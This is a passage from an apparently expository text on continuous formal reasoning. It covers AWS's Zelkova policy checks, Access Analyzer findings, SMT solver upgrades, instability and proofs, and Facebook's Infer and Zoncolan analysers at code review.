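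These results come from AWS, and the figure of 99.999% within three seconds includes many policies that were trivial to check. An initial simplification left only 225,215 of the 700,000 for the new method, which timed out on seven of them, a success rate of about 99.997%. The tests ran on a computer with 96 processors, but the live service runs on AWS Lambda, which runs programs on demand, so its times may differ.

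The work needed to amend a property therefore depends on the kind of amendment. Changing the limit of 2²⁴ would only mean editing a number. But moving from a rule about individual requests to a rule about how many addresses they come from took new research, including proofs that the two formulas are correct.

The amended property also affected policies that nobody had edited. AWS warns in its guide that S3 cuts off other accounts' access to buckets whose existing policies use address ranges broader than /8, or broader than /32 in the newer address format, IPv6. A customer who read only the guide might think that two separate /8 ranges were acceptable, but the method in the paper adds them together, and the total exceeds the limit.

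### Comparing a new policy with the old one

Block Public Access tests one property that AWS chose for everyone. Access Analyzer's custom policy checks let customers test for changes that matter to them. AWS launched Access Analyzer in late 2019 and announced these checks later, in AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. They were available by July 12, 2024, when AWS extended them, according to a note on the blog page AWS's *Automated reasoning*. There are now three:

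- CheckNoNewAccess compares an existing policy with a proposed one and tests whether the proposed one allows anything new.
- CheckAccessNotGranted tests whether a policy allows any permission on a list, such as permission to turn off the audit log.
- CheckNoPublicAccess, the 2024 addition, tests whether a policy can give the public access to a certain type of resource.

According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, PASS means that the updated policy allows no new access and FAIL means that it "might" allow some, so only PASS is a definite claim. AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* describes the results of the CheckAccessNotGranted check in the same way. When CheckNoNewAccess returns FAIL, the response can identify a policy statement and describe the reason, but it has no field for an example of a newly allowed request.

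Customers can run the comparison while editing a policy in AWS's web console. If they did not intend to grant new access, AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* tells them to revise the policy and recheck it until the tool finds no new access. AWS charges for each comparison.

They can also build the checks into a deployment pipeline, the series of automatic steps that takes a change from a developer's computer to the live system. In AWS's walkthrough, a developer proposes a policy change, and the pipeline checks it and posts any failures as a comment, so reviewers can use the result to decide whether to accept the change.

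The developer in this walkthrough adds the permission `dynamodb:Delete*`. The security team's list of sensitive permissions contains `dynamodb:DeleteTable`. CheckAccessNotGranted returns FAIL because the wildcard includes deleting tables. A script that searched the policy for "DeleteTable" would have missed the problem.

Huawei Cloud's *Checking Whether a Policy Has New Access* documents a check that compares the old and new policies, as AWS's check does.

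### An edit that looks narrower

In AWS's introductory example, the new policy drops a condition from an allow statement, which a careful reviewer would notice. Adding a condition to a deny statement is a less obvious mistake.

Suppose the university course cs240 has a policy that lets students and teaching assistants read all its files, except that students may not read the answers. The administrator decides that students should read course files only from the university's private network, and adds a condition about the network to the deny statement:

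| Version | Effect | Principal | Action | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | allow | students, tas | getObject | `cs240/*` | none |
| Before | deny | students | getObject | cs240/Answer.pdf | none |
| After | allow | students, tas | getObject | `cs240/*` | none |
| After | deny | students | getObject | cs240/Answer.pdf | the request comes from outside vpc-111bbb222 |

The new version is longer, has an extra condition and mentions blocking outsiders, so it looks stricter. To test this, a solver looks for a request that satisfies "After and not Before". The answer is SAT, and this is a counterexample:

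```
principal:      students
action:         getObject
resource:       cs240/Answer.pdf
aws:SourceVpc:  vpc-111bbb222
```

A student on the university's network can now read the answers. The old deny statement covered this request, but the new one covers only requests from outside the network. The reverse query, "Before and not After", is UNSAT, so the edit removed no access. Students can still read every other course file from anywhere.

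The administrator should instead restore the original deny statement and add another that denies all getObject requests for `cs240/*` from outside the network. This version allows only requests that the old one also allowed, so the comparison should return PASS. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (Gacek, 2020) used a deny statement of this kind to show that Zelkova can prove a bucket is inaccessible from outside one network.

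### What a PASS preserves

A PASS means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not, so if the old policy stayed within some upper limit on access, the new one does too. This holds for every such limit, including ones nobody has written down, so a customer can use the check without first writing a specification. The rule is reversed for a safety specification, where an old proof still holds if people relax the specification.

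But a PASS doesn't show that the new policy meets a guarantee the old one didn't. If the course policy already let strangers read the exam, an edit that only removed the teaching assistants' access would pass, and strangers could still read the exam. A PASS also doesn't show that people keep the access they need. A new policy that allows nothing always passes, even though it locks out the whole university.

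CheckNoNewAccess also compares only two documents, although several policies may apply to the same user. Suppose one policy lets an employee read all files, and a second only denies access to the payroll files. Somebody then edits the second policy to deny only this year's payroll files. On its own, the second policy allows nothing before or after the edit, so the comparison should find no new access. But the employee can now read the payroll files from earlier years. To catch this, a tool has to analyse the policies together, as Barnett and colleagues' tool does.

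Many amendments are meant to widen access, for instance when a program starts using a new service. This check should return FAIL for all of them, whether they open one extra file to one colleague or the whole bucket to the public. The other two checks can identify some dangerous cases, but a person still has to decide whether the new access is appropriate.

If a customer always compares a policy with its previous version, a permission approved by mistake becomes part of the next baseline, and later comparisons will not flag it. AWS's pipeline avoids this by comparing every proposed version with a fixed reference policy that sets the maximum permissions. The reference policy in the walkthrough denies permission to pass certain sensitive roles to AWS services, so a change that grants this permission fails no matter what earlier reviewers approved. This approach requires the customer to write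 a specification, and somebody must amend it when the limits need to change.

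## Access Analyzer and the removal of written specifications

A fixed reference policy helps only if somebody writes it, and AWS found that most customers wouldn't write one. Solvers could already check a policy in a fraction of a second, so people were the bottleneck. Usually developers wrote the policies and a security engineer wrote a specification of what was acceptable. Zelkova then returned a yes or a no, which didn't show the engineer whether the specification itself was right.

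According to *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020), Zelkova users had to work out which criteria mattered, express them as formal queries and interpret the results. Only some advanced users did this directly.

In her 2022 CAV keynote, Neha Rungta described AWS's solution, in which AWS services put the questions to Zelkova on customers' behalf. This is fairly simple for Block Public Access, because one question suits nearly every customer. But AWS can't know which partner company should be able to read a particular file. IAM Access Analyzer therefore lists who has access, without trying to decide whether the policy is correct, and a person accepts or rejects each item, which AWS calls a finding.

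The customer still has to choose a zone of trust in advance, either a single account or an organisation, which is a group of accounts under common management. Access Analyzer treats access from inside the zone as safe and reports access from outside it. The zone is a very coarse specification, but a customer can set it with a few clicks. AWS took a couple of years to arrive at this idea.

### What a finding has to do

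A complete list of allowed requests would be exact but useless. There are 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses, and a request combines several such fields. Backes and colleagues wanted a short list of general descriptions instead, and set three requirements for it:

- Sound: every request that the policy allows falls under some finding. A person who judges each finding safe can then conclude that the whole policy is safe.
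- Precise: the findings stay close to what the policy really allows. "Everybody has access" is a sound summary of any policy, but it is useful only if everybody does.
- Compact: the list is short enough for a person to review.

The method is called stratified predicate abstraction. A predicate here is a true-or-false statement about one field of a request, such as "the request comes from vpc-a". The method is an abstraction because it treats all requests that satisfy the same predicates alike, and it is stratified because it searches from general descriptions to specific ones.

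### Two networks and two organisations

The example in the 2020 paper is a policy with three statements about private networks and organisations:

| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| allow | the network is vpc-a or vpc-b |
| allow | the organisation is o-2 |
| deny | the network is vpc-b and the organisation is not o-1 |

Access Analyzer first reads the policy and extracts the values it mentions. This gives three classes of network (vpc-a, vpc-b and "other") and three classes of organisation (o-1, o-2 and "other"), where "other" covers every value the policy doesn't mention. This step works because the policy's text contains the distinctions that affect its decisions. A trained neural network contains no text from which a tool could extract such a list.

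Three classes of network and three of organisation give nine combinations, which Backes and colleagues call cubes. Zelkova can test whether the policy allows any request in each one:

| | o-1 | o-2 | other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| vpc-b | allowed | refused | refused |
| other network | refused | allowed | refused |

Access Analyzer could report the five allowed cubes as five findings. That would be correct but longer than necessary, since "the network is vpc-a" describes the whole first row. Real policies have more fields, and each additional field multiplies the number of cubes.

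The algorithm therefore starts with the most general description, "any network, any organisation", and works towards more specific ones. For each description, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows a request that fits that description but none of the more specific ones. If so, the description becomes a finding. If not, the algorithm can safely replace it with the more specific ones, because together they cover every allowed request that fits it.

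| Query | Description | Requests to test | Does the policy allow any? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any network, any organisation | other network, other organisation | No | Split |
| 2 | vpc-a, any organisation | vpc-a, other organisation | Yes | Finding |
| 3 | vpc-b, any organisation | vpc-b, other organisation | No | Split |
| 4 | any network, o-1 | other network, o-1 | No | Split |
| 5 | any network, o-2 | other network, o-2 | Yes | Finding |
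| 6 | vpc-b, o-1 | vpc-b, o-1 | Yes | Finding |

The splits after queries 3 and 4 also produce "vpc-a, o-1" and "vpc-b, o-2", but existing findings already cover both, so the algorithm skips them. It ends after six queries with three findings:

- The network is vpc-a.
- The organisation is o-2.
- The network is vpc-b and the organisation is o-1.

If the policy had simply allowed everyone, query 1 would have returned "yes" and the search would have ended with a single finding.

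This search works only if any two predicates about the same field are either nested or share no values. Accounts and users fit this pattern because each user belongs to one account. The algorithm tries "anyone in account 123" before "user A in account 123", so a policy that admits the whole account produces one finding instead of one for each user.

Backes and colleagues prove that the algorithm always produces a sound list, that each finding contains an allowed request that no narrower description would include, and that no finding is redundant.

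### Where the findings lose precision

The finding "the organisation is o-2" is too broad because it includes requests from o-2 through vpc-b, which the policy refuses. An exact finding would be "the organisation is o-2 and the network is not vpc-b". AWS chose to leave out such negations because they would make findings harder for people to judge.

The list includes every request the policy allows, but it may also include some that it doesn't, so a reviewer may worry about access that the policy already blocks.

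The imprecision also means that an amendment can leave the findings unchanged. Suppose somebody changes the deny statement to exempt o-2 as well as o-1. The policy now allows o-2 access through vpc-b, where it used to refuse it, but the algorithm returns the same three findings. A direct comparison of the two versions, like the custom policy check CheckNoNewAccess, should fail this edit. But whoever accepted the finding "the organisation is o-2" accepted access from any network, so the new version stays within what that person approved.

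### The evaluation

Backes and colleagues drew 1,387 policies at random from a collection of policies in use and counted the possible findings for each. To test difficult cases, they set aside every policy with fewer than ten. That left 165, so about 88% of the sample was simple by this measure. The remaining policies ranged from 56 to 810 lines, with a median of 91.

The algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding for every policy except one, which took 2,267. For 85% of the 165 policies, it returned at most half of the possible findings, and for 64% it returned at most a fifth. The median policy needed 22% of the possible queries, and only 15% of policies needed all of them.

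Everyone who wrote the paper worked at AWS, and they had no earlier tool to compare with because the problem was new. They also measured compactness relative to the number of possible findings, so a policy with 200 findings out of a possible 1,000 would score well, even though few people would read all 200 carefully. They did not measure whether reviewers understood the findings or made the right decisions about them.

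### Accepting and rejecting findings

Each finding identifies the resource, the outside party with access and the permissions granted. If a reviewer considers the access intentional, they archive the finding. Otherwise they edit the policy, and Access Analyzer runs again and marks the finding "resolved" if the access is gone.

AWS advises customers to work through the list until no active findings remain. Any new finding then comes from a recent change. Suppose a customer has archived the three findings in the example, and a developer adds organisation o-3 to the second allow statement. The algorithm returns a fourth finding, "the organisation is o-3", and the reviewer only has to consider that one. The archived findings work like a specification that the customer built one decision at a time, without writing any logic.

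Approving a finding in IAM Access Analyzer doesn't automatically approve later changes to how the resource is shared. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, a policy that shares the same resource under different permissions or conditions produces a new finding, which somebody has to review.

Customers can also write archive rules, which accept matching findings automatically. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* gives a default limit of 100 rules per analyzer and a maximum of 1,000. A customer who relies on these rules is writing a specification again, and a rule that is too broad could later hide a dangerous finding.

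This division of labour gives people a chance to catch some errors that Block Public Access misses. If a developer mistypes an account number, Access Analyzer lists the wrong account as external, but the reviewer still has to notice that the number is wrong. Access Analyzer has no information about who owns the account, and it doesn't check whether anyone there has ever used the access. In IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (2025), Haberkorn of AWS says that the customer knows which access is intended and the tool reveals the paths that exist.

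When the tool can't fully determine whether a statement gives an outsider access, it reports a finding anyway. This keeps missed cases rare but adds to the reviewer's work.

### Keeping the findings current

Customers keep changing their policies, so proving something about a policy once, as engineers often do, is not enough. Access Analyzer reanalyses a policy after each change, and it periodically reanalyses every policy in case it missed a change.

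For access from outside the zone of trust, AWS gives these times in its current documentation:

| Event | Time until reanalysis |
|---|---|
| A customer adds or edits a policy | About 30 minutes |
| A customer edits the policy of an S3 access point that spans several regions | Up to 6 hours |
| AWS fails to deliver the log entry that reports a change | Next periodic scan, within 24 hours |
| A customer edits a resource control policy, which limits access across an organisation | Next periodic scan, within 24 hours |

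A customer can also request an immediate rescan. But the new policy is already in force during these delays, so an outsider may have access for half an hour or longer before a finding appears. To avoid this, customers can preview the findings for a proposed policy before they put it into effect.

The service has also had to cover new types of resource. It covered five when AWS (2019) launched it and now covers 15 for external access.

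### A billion queries a day

In five years, Zelkova's use grew from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion a day. AWS attributes this growth mainly to Access Analyzer, which customers can turn on with one click. It then analyses their policies after every update and at regular intervals.

The billion figure counts solver queries, not amendments. The example policy needs six queries for one analysis, so if Access Analyzer repeated all six every day, the policy would generate 2,190 queries in a year even if nobody edited it. A single edit to a complicated policy can also require many queries.

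The scope of the figure varies by source. Dunham, in *Zelkova*, gives over a billion queries a day for Zelkova alone, although the talk's full title includes "100 Million+". Whalen, in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, gives more than a billion for all of Amazon's uses of such solvers, including checks on code and hardware. The University of Washington figure covers only the solver cvc5, across several products. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* (2026) puts the total for the company's automated reasoning services at "billions".

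IT Brew's *AWS doubles down on IAM and network protection capabilities at re:Inforce* (2025) reports an even larger number, the 1.2 billion calls that IAM handles each second. These calls are access requests, which need no new proof.

AWS does not appear to have published a count of policy changes. The billion queries show that the company can repeat its analysis constantly, but not how often policies change.

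### Several policies at once

The 2020 algorithm summarises one policy at a time. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues described IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, a tool they built to analyse several policies together.

When a storage policy names only a role's account, Zelkova finds no permission for the role itself. The new tool therefore evaluates the storage policy twice, once with the role as the requester and once with the role's account. If no policy denies the request, the role gets access exactly when

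(its own policy allows it) and (the storage policy allows the role or allows the account).

The tool combines these conditions into one formula for the solvers. To test the tool's model of the authorization engine, Barnett and colleagues generated about 1,500 cases covering the possible combinations of policy types and of allow, implicit deny and explicit deny. The model and the engine agreed on all of them. A separate program based on AWS's public documentation got two edge cases wrong, and AWS changed the documentation as a result. The tests did not cover the many ways to word each policy, and Barnett and colleagues relied on earlier testing of Zelkova for that.

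The median analysis took 182 milliseconds, and the tool handles about two million requests a week. An Amazon security team had been using custom code to combine policies. On 3,819 of the team's requests, the new tool gave the same answers as that code but took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The team switched anyway, partly because the tests gave it more confidence in the model.

Amazon also uses the tool before it changes a service control policy, which sets the maximum permissions for many accounts. A mistake in one could expose data or stop applications across an organisation. The check evaluates the proposed version together with the policies of the affected users and roles. It tests whether the change would permit any access that should never be allowed or remove any that applications need. Somebody has to specify the forbidden and the necessary access in advance, so this check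 requires the written specification that Access Analyzer was designed to avoid.

AWS (2025) added internal access findings to Access Analyzer in June. These findings list which users and roles inside an organisation can reach selected resources, based on all relevant types of policy. Barnett and colleagues had planned to offer customers this kind of audit, so the feature probably uses their model.

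The internal analysis is more limited than the external one. Customers have to choose which resources it monitors, and it doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. It also runs every 24 hours instead of within half an hour of an edit, so an employee could have unintended access for about a day before a finding appears.

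## Replacing the solvers under a running service

AWS runs Zelkova on the same policies repeatedly, so a new solver version can change a customer's result even when the policy and the property being checked stay the same. In the 2022 keynote, Rungta described what happened when AWS tried to replace one of Zelkova's solvers.

### From CVC4 to cvc5

CVC4 was one of the solvers that Zelkova ran in parallel. Its successor, cvc5, could produce proofs of its UNSAT answers that another program could check. AWS wanted these proofs and planned to replace CVC4 with cvc5.

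Amazon's engineers compared CVC4 with cvc5 version 0.0.4 on about 15,000 queries from Zelkova. They chose queries that took between 1 and 30 seconds and gave each solver a 30-second limit. These were hard queries, since Zelkova answers most in a fraction of a second. cvc5 answered some queries on which CVC4 timed out, but it also timed out on some that CVC4 could answer. Rungta plotted the gains and losses without giving totals, so it is unclear how common the losses were.

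AWS then found and fixed the fault in cvc5 that was causing certain timeouts. Even then, CVC4 was twice as fast as cvc5 on many of the easier queries, which had originally taken about a second. Customers would notice this, because they have to wait for Zelkova's answer when they edit an S3 bucket policy, and the solvers account for most of the wait.

Researchers outside Amazon have found similar setbacks. In *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*, Winterer and Su (2024) ran 61 releases of Z3, CVC4 and cvc5 on eight million small formulas. With an eight-second limit, early cvc5 releases solved over 5,000 fewer bit-vector formulas than the last CVC4 release tested.

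Z3 also became slower on short time limits. Winterer and Su traced the largest drop in performance to a change that made one of Z3's internal tables start out 64 times as large. A researcher had proposed the change because it sped up one application. The drop usually disappeared when the time limit was longer than an eighth of a second, but many of Zelkova's queries finish in about that time or less.

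### Why one lost query matters

AWS treats a timeout as public access, so if the new solver times out on a query the old one could answer, people may be locked out of a bucket whose policy nobody has changed. Rungta considered even one such case unacceptable.

Her other example is a smart lock. Internet-connected devices depend on the same security checks, so if the new solver times out on a query the old one could answer, someone might be locked out of their home.

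An average would hide this problem. A new version that solved a hundred more queries but failed on one that the old version solved would score better in a solver competition, but AWS would still have to explain that failure to a customer. The comparison also used a 30-second limit, while Block Public Access gives Zelkova only three seconds. A query that slowed from two seconds to four would pass the comparison but time out in Block Public Access.

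### Keeping both solvers

AWS decided to add cvc5 to the portfolio and keep CVC4. If solvers 1 to n take times t₁ to tₙ on a query, the portfolio takes

min(t₁, …, tₙ).

Adding a solver can't increase this minimum, as long as each solver has enough computing power of its own. Removing one can. Some invented times for a portfolio of just these two solvers show the difference:

| Query | CVC4 | cvc5 | If cvc5 replaces CVC4 | If AWS keeps both |
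|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | timeout | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| B | 5 s | timeout | timeout | 5 s |
| C | 1 s | 2 s | 2 s | 1 s |

AWS added cvc5 0.0.7 alongside CVC4 and two variants of Z3. When cvc5 1.0.0 came out, AWS again had to decide whether to upgrade or add another version, because early experiments showed that the new release was slower than each of the older cvc5 versions on some queries. Rungta did not yet have a clear answer.

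The portfolio takes more work to maintain as it grows. If somebody finds a bug in an old solver version that AWS still uses, AWS has to patch it. Each additional solver is also another possible source of wrong answers, because Zelkova accepts whichever answer comes first.

The portfolio kept changing and later included NFA2SAT. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* gives a figure of about a billion cvc5 checks a day across AWS, which suggests that cvc5 now does much of the company's solving.

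### The same formula in a different order

Rungta also tested how much the wording of a formula affects solving time. AWS made five shuffled versions of each query in the same set, using the standard shuffler from the annual SMT solver competition. The shuffler reorders the parts of a formula and renames its variables without changing its meaning. AWS recorded the shortest, longest and average solving times across the original and its five shuffled versions.

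cvc5 solved more queries than CVC4 on the original formulas, but its times varied much more when the formulas were shuffled, and it timed out on several. Comparing the solvers on only the original formulas would not have revealed this weakness.

Order matters because a solver has to choose what to try first, and the order and names in the formula can influence that choice. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (2025), give a small example from Z3. The formula contains two claims:

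```
A(0) or B(0)
for every x:  not A(x) and not B(x)
```

The claims contradict each other, so the correct answer is UNSAT. But the formula contains an instruction to apply the second claim only to values of x for which A(x) comes up in the search. If Z3 first makes A(0) true, it applies the second claim to 0 and finds the contradiction. If it first makes B(0) true, that satisfies the first claim, so Z3 ignores A(0), never applies the second claim and returns "unknown". When Z3 chooses between them at random, it finds the contradiction half the time.

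A small edit to a policy could therefore turn a customer's fast check into a slow one. Even swapping two statements might do so, although AWS's authorization engine ignores their order. The risk is probably low for most policies, since the shuffling experiment used only queries that were already hard. But customers can't easily predict which edits will slow a check, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on the solver.

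AWS's own changes carry the same risk. When AWS adds a feature to the policy language or a new use for Zelkova, it may have to change how Zelkova translates policies into formulas. Rungta described this as slow work that takes much trial and error to find a translation that is both correct and fast.

### Whether instability can be fixed

Researchers call this sensitivity "instability". Rungta considered it fundamentally hard to remove because solvers' search strategies have some inherent randomness. Cebeci and colleagues conjecture instead that most instability in practice comes from fixable engineering faults.

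They examined 11 unstable queries, most of them from program verification, and found a specific cause for each:

| Cause | Queries | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in Z3 | 6 | Three patches, now part of Z3 |
| Unsuitable settings | 2 | Changing one setting for each query |
| Wrong expectations of how Z3 works | 3 | Rewriting the formula |

Three queries had timed out after a minute in every variant tested. Once the bugs were fixed, Z3 solved them in under a second.

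Eleven queries are weak evidence for a claim about most instability. Cebeci and colleagues did not choose them systematically, and they picked some because they were relatively simple, which may have made a fixable cause easier to find. All 11 involved Z3, and none came from access policies. The work also took several person-days per query, after months of training. Cebeci and colleagues accept that solvers will always need shortcuts because the underlying problems are so hard, but they argue that developers can make the shortcuts that already work well more reliable.

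AWS's experience fits both views. Engineers fixed a fault that was one cause of the cvc5 timeouts, but cvc5 was still slower than CVC4 on the easier queries.

There has been some progress since. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) describes a way to put a formula into a standard form before solving it, so that shuffled versions look more alike. It reports better stability on average with little effect on speed, although shuffled versions do not always end up identical. Normalization helps with harmless rewording, but an edit that changes a policy's meaning still produces a different formula. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) tackles the problem inside Z3 by changing how the solver applies claims about "every x".

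Upgrades still cause trouble. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) report in *Sundance* that moving from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0 broke proofs in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The upgrade affected Verus's standard library, its tests and six projects that depend on it.

### More processors

Rungta also called for more research on parallel solving. In a portfolio like Zelkova's, each solver runs independently on the whole query. *Massively Parallel Bit-Precise Verification with Bitwuzla and Mallob*, by Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner, describes a system in which parallel searches, running on up to 768 processor cores, share intermediate results. Amazon helped fund the work.

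On problems that took the ordinary solver at least five minutes, the system was on average 9.9 times as fast with 48 cores and 15.6 times as fast with 768. Using 16 times as many cores therefore made it less than 60% faster. Easier problems benefited less, and some became slower. This kind of parallelism could help with the rare query that times out, but it would do little for the many that finish in milliseconds. The system also does not support strings, which Zelkova needs for names and wildcards.

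### Proofs for UNSAT answers

Speed was only part of AWS's problem, since AWS had wanted cvc5 for the proofs it produces. A SAT answer comes with an example that is easy to check. If a solver reports that a policy lets a stranger read a file, another program can check this by evaluating the policy on the example request.

An UNSAT answer comes with no such example, and a bug could make the solver miss a violating request. This is the more dangerous mistake for AWS, because Zelkova would then report an open bucket as safe.

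Such bugs do occur in Z3 and cvc5, which have 519,367 and 358,294 lines of code by Shah and colleagues' count, excluding comments and tests. Winterer and Su reported 102 bugs in the two solvers, and the developers confirmed 84. Thirteen of the confirmed bugs made a solver return a wrong SAT or UNSAT answer. One of these made cvc5 0.0.7, the version that AWS added, return UNSAT for a simple formula that could be true. That formula involved a cosine, which no access policy uses. In the same tests, recent releases of both solvers gave no wrong SAT or UNSAT answers, including on strings.

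A proof lets a separate program check an UNSAT answer without repeating the search. For the door that admits badges of level 3 and above, the solver had to show that no admitted badge is below level 2. A proof could be this short:

```
1. level >= 3                        (from the formula)
2. level < 2                         (from the formula)
3. not (level >= 3) or not (level < 2)   (arithmetic)
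4. contradiction                     (from 1, 2 and 3)
```

The checker only has to confirm that line 3 is true of all numbers and that line 4 follows from the other three. How the solver found the proof does not matter.

Proofs could also make upgrades less risky. If the policy, the property and the translation have not changed, a checker could confirm a stored proof even when the new solver would time out looking for one. An edited policy would generally still need a new proof.

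### What proofs cost

The difficulty is that a solver has to record its reasoning, which takes time and may require it to turn off some of its shortcuts. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, built a small solver called Sundance that produces a proof for every UNSAT answer. It has 13,612 lines of code. They compared it with Z3 on queries from three program verification tools, with a limit of 60 seconds:

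| Source of queries | Z3 without proofs | Z3 with proofs | Sundance, with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus (queries not used in development) | 99.8% solved | 97.7% solved | 90.2% solved |
| Dafny | 98.0% solved | 66.5% solved | 73.7% solved |
| F* | 97.8% solved | 97.7% solved | 56.7% solved |

With proofs turned on, Z3 still solved almost all of the F* queries but could no longer solve nearly a third of the Dafny ones. The comparison favours Z3 without proofs, because every query came from a project that developers had already verified with Z3. Sundance can't do Zelkova's work because it supports neither strings nor bit vectors.

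Average overhead can again be misleading. *Case Study* (2025), on a different kind of prover called Vampire, reports that producing proofs added 24.5% to the work on average. But some problems took up to ten times as much work, and three took almost a hundred times. A service that must not lose any queries would have to plan for those cases.

The proofs also have to be checked. For Sundance, the checker confirmed every proof except one, on which it ran out of time. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), which concerns a related type of solver, reports that recording a proof typically added only 19% to the solving time, but checking it took about 43 times as long as solving the problem. AWS could return an answer first and check the proof afterwards, but it would be relying on an unchecked answer in the meantime.

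The checker has to handle every kind of step in a proof, and cvc5's proof format has more than 662 kinds, including steps about strings. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that translates cvc5's proofs into Lean, whose small core checks each step. The tool supports about 200 kinds of step. Shah and colleagues report that program verification tools still accept their solvers' answers without checking the proofs.

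## Program analysis at code review at Facebook and Amazon

Programmers revise software constantly, just as customers revise access policies, but programs are much harder to analyse because they have loops and changing data. Facebook (now Meta) and Amazon nevertheless run formal analysis on changes to their own software during code review. The property they check, for example that an app never crashes on a missing value, usually stays the same when the program changes.

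Facebook's tools analyse tens of millions of lines of code automatically but miss some bugs. Amazon's s2n project proves much stronger properties of a small amount of cryptographic code. Those proofs took specialists months to write, and people occasionally have to repair them.

In *Continuous Reasoning*, O'Hearn (2018) gave that name to formal reasoning about a codebase that keeps pace with programmers' changes. O'Hearn, who worked on Facebook's tools, wanted an analysis that could handle millions of lines of code but took only "low tens of minutes" for each change. It could then post comments during code review, when other programmers read a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Facebook (2019) reported that programmers were modifying its code hundreds of thousands of times a week, and that its analyser had to run on every change.

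### One analysis, two fix rates

That analyser is Infer, which looks for bugs in source code without running it. Infer grew out of academic research, and Facebook acquired it in 2013 by buying the start-up that made it. One bug it looks for is the null dereference, where a program tries to use a missing value and usually crashes.

At first, the Infer team ran the tool every night on all of Facebook's Android code. They went through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none. The team had worked hard to reduce false alarms and thought less than 20% of the reports were false, so false alarms alone could hardly explain this.

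The team then began running Infer at diff time, so that it commented on each proposed code change (a "diff" at Facebook) during review. Developers fixed over 70% of the issues, even though the analysis and its false alarm rate had not changed. In a later keynote, *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, O'Hearn (2023) dated this "stark lesson" to 2014.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations:

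- Context switching: a developer who gets a report about old code has to put aside their current work and remember how that code functions. During review, they are already thinking about the code in question.
- Relevance: it is hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, and whoever introduced it may have left the company. The author of a diff is probably the right person to fix a bug that the diff introduces.

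This was not a controlled experiment, and the two sets of bugs may have differed in importance. The nightly run listed bugs that might have been in the code for years without causing trouble, whereas the comments on diffs concerned new ones. The nightly sample was also small, but the gap in fix rates is so large that timing probably accounts for much of it. Fix rates also depend on the kind of bug. Developers fixed about 50% of the bugs reported by a later analysis of concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, although they said they valued these reports because such errors are hard to debug.

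### How Infer analyses a change quickly

Infer analyses each procedure (a named piece of code that other code can call) separately and stores a short summary of what the procedure needs and what it may do. When it reaches a call to that procedure, it uses the summary instead of the procedure's code, so it doesn't reanalyse the whole program for each diff.

An analysis of this kind is compositional, meaning that it works out the result for a whole program from the results for its parts:

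summary of p = analysis of (the code of p, the summaries of the procedures p calls).

Suppose a shop's software has three procedures, and every user record contains an email address:

```
find_user(id):     return the user's record, or null if there is none

get_email(id):     u = find_user(id)
                   if u is null, return ""
                   return u.email

send_receipt(id):  e = get_email(id)
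                   if length(e) > 0, send the receipt to e
```

The summary of `find_user` is "may return null". The summary of `get_email` is "never returns null", because `get_email` handles the case of a missing user. `send_receipt` is therefore safe from the crash that measuring the length of null would cause.

A programmer now edits `get_email`. Whether its caller needs a new analysis depends on whether its summary changes:

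| Edit to `get_email` | New summary | Procedures to reanalyse |
|---|---|---|
| It converts the address to lower case | Never returns null, as before | `get_email` |
| It returns null instead of "" when there is no user | May return null | `get_email` and `send_receipt` |

`find_user` needs no new analysis in either case because it doesn't call `get_email`. After the second edit, the analysis of `send_receipt` finds a possible crash in code that the programmer didn't touch. Callers of `send_receipt` would need a new analysis only if its summary changed too. If procedures call each other in a circle, the analyser must repeat the analysis until their summaries stop changing.

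By default, however, Infer reports only new issues in files that the diff changes. If `send_receipt` is in another file, Infer may not report the crash during review, and finding it might require running Infer on the whole codebase.

Infer generates the summaries automatically. It uses separation logic, a theory for reasoning about a program one part at a time, and guesses the conditions each procedure needs to run safely. To keep the summaries short, it leaves out details that don't matter for the property being checked. For a security analysis, for instance, a summary may only need to record whether an outsider can control the value that a procedure returns.

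The summaries let Infer find bugs that span many procedures. In OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, it found a null dereference whose explanation had 61 steps and went five procedures deep. In 2017 Facebook's engineers looked at fixes for null dereferences, security issues and data races (where two parts of a program access the same memory at once and at least one changes it). In each category, more than half of the fixes were for bugs involving more than one procedure.

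To show only new issues, Infer analyses the code before and after the diff and compares the results. It identifies each issue by its type and the parts of the error message that don't depend on location, so an old bug that moves to another line isn't reported as new.

The early version of Infer described in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2015) also relied on stored results. It ran a full analysis of the Android and iOS code every night, which could take over four hours, and cached the results so that it could comment on a diff within ten minutes. By 2019 Infer took about 15 minutes on average, including the time to fetch and build the code. Analysing an entire app could still take more than an hour, which Facebook considered too slow for review.

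### Adding a rule to Zoncolan

Facebook built a second tool, Zoncolan, to find security and privacy bugs in its website code, which has over 100 million lines and is written in Facebook's own programming language, Hack. Zoncolan also summarises procedures, and it analyses all the code in less than 30 minutes on a server with 24 processor cores.

Zoncolan tracks data from places that outsiders control to places where that data could do harm. In one example, a web page puts a group member's ID into the address where it will send a form. An attacker can supply `../../users/delete_user/` as the ID, which redirects the form and deletes the user's account. Zoncolan follows the ID through the procedures that handle it and reports that an outsider can influence the address.

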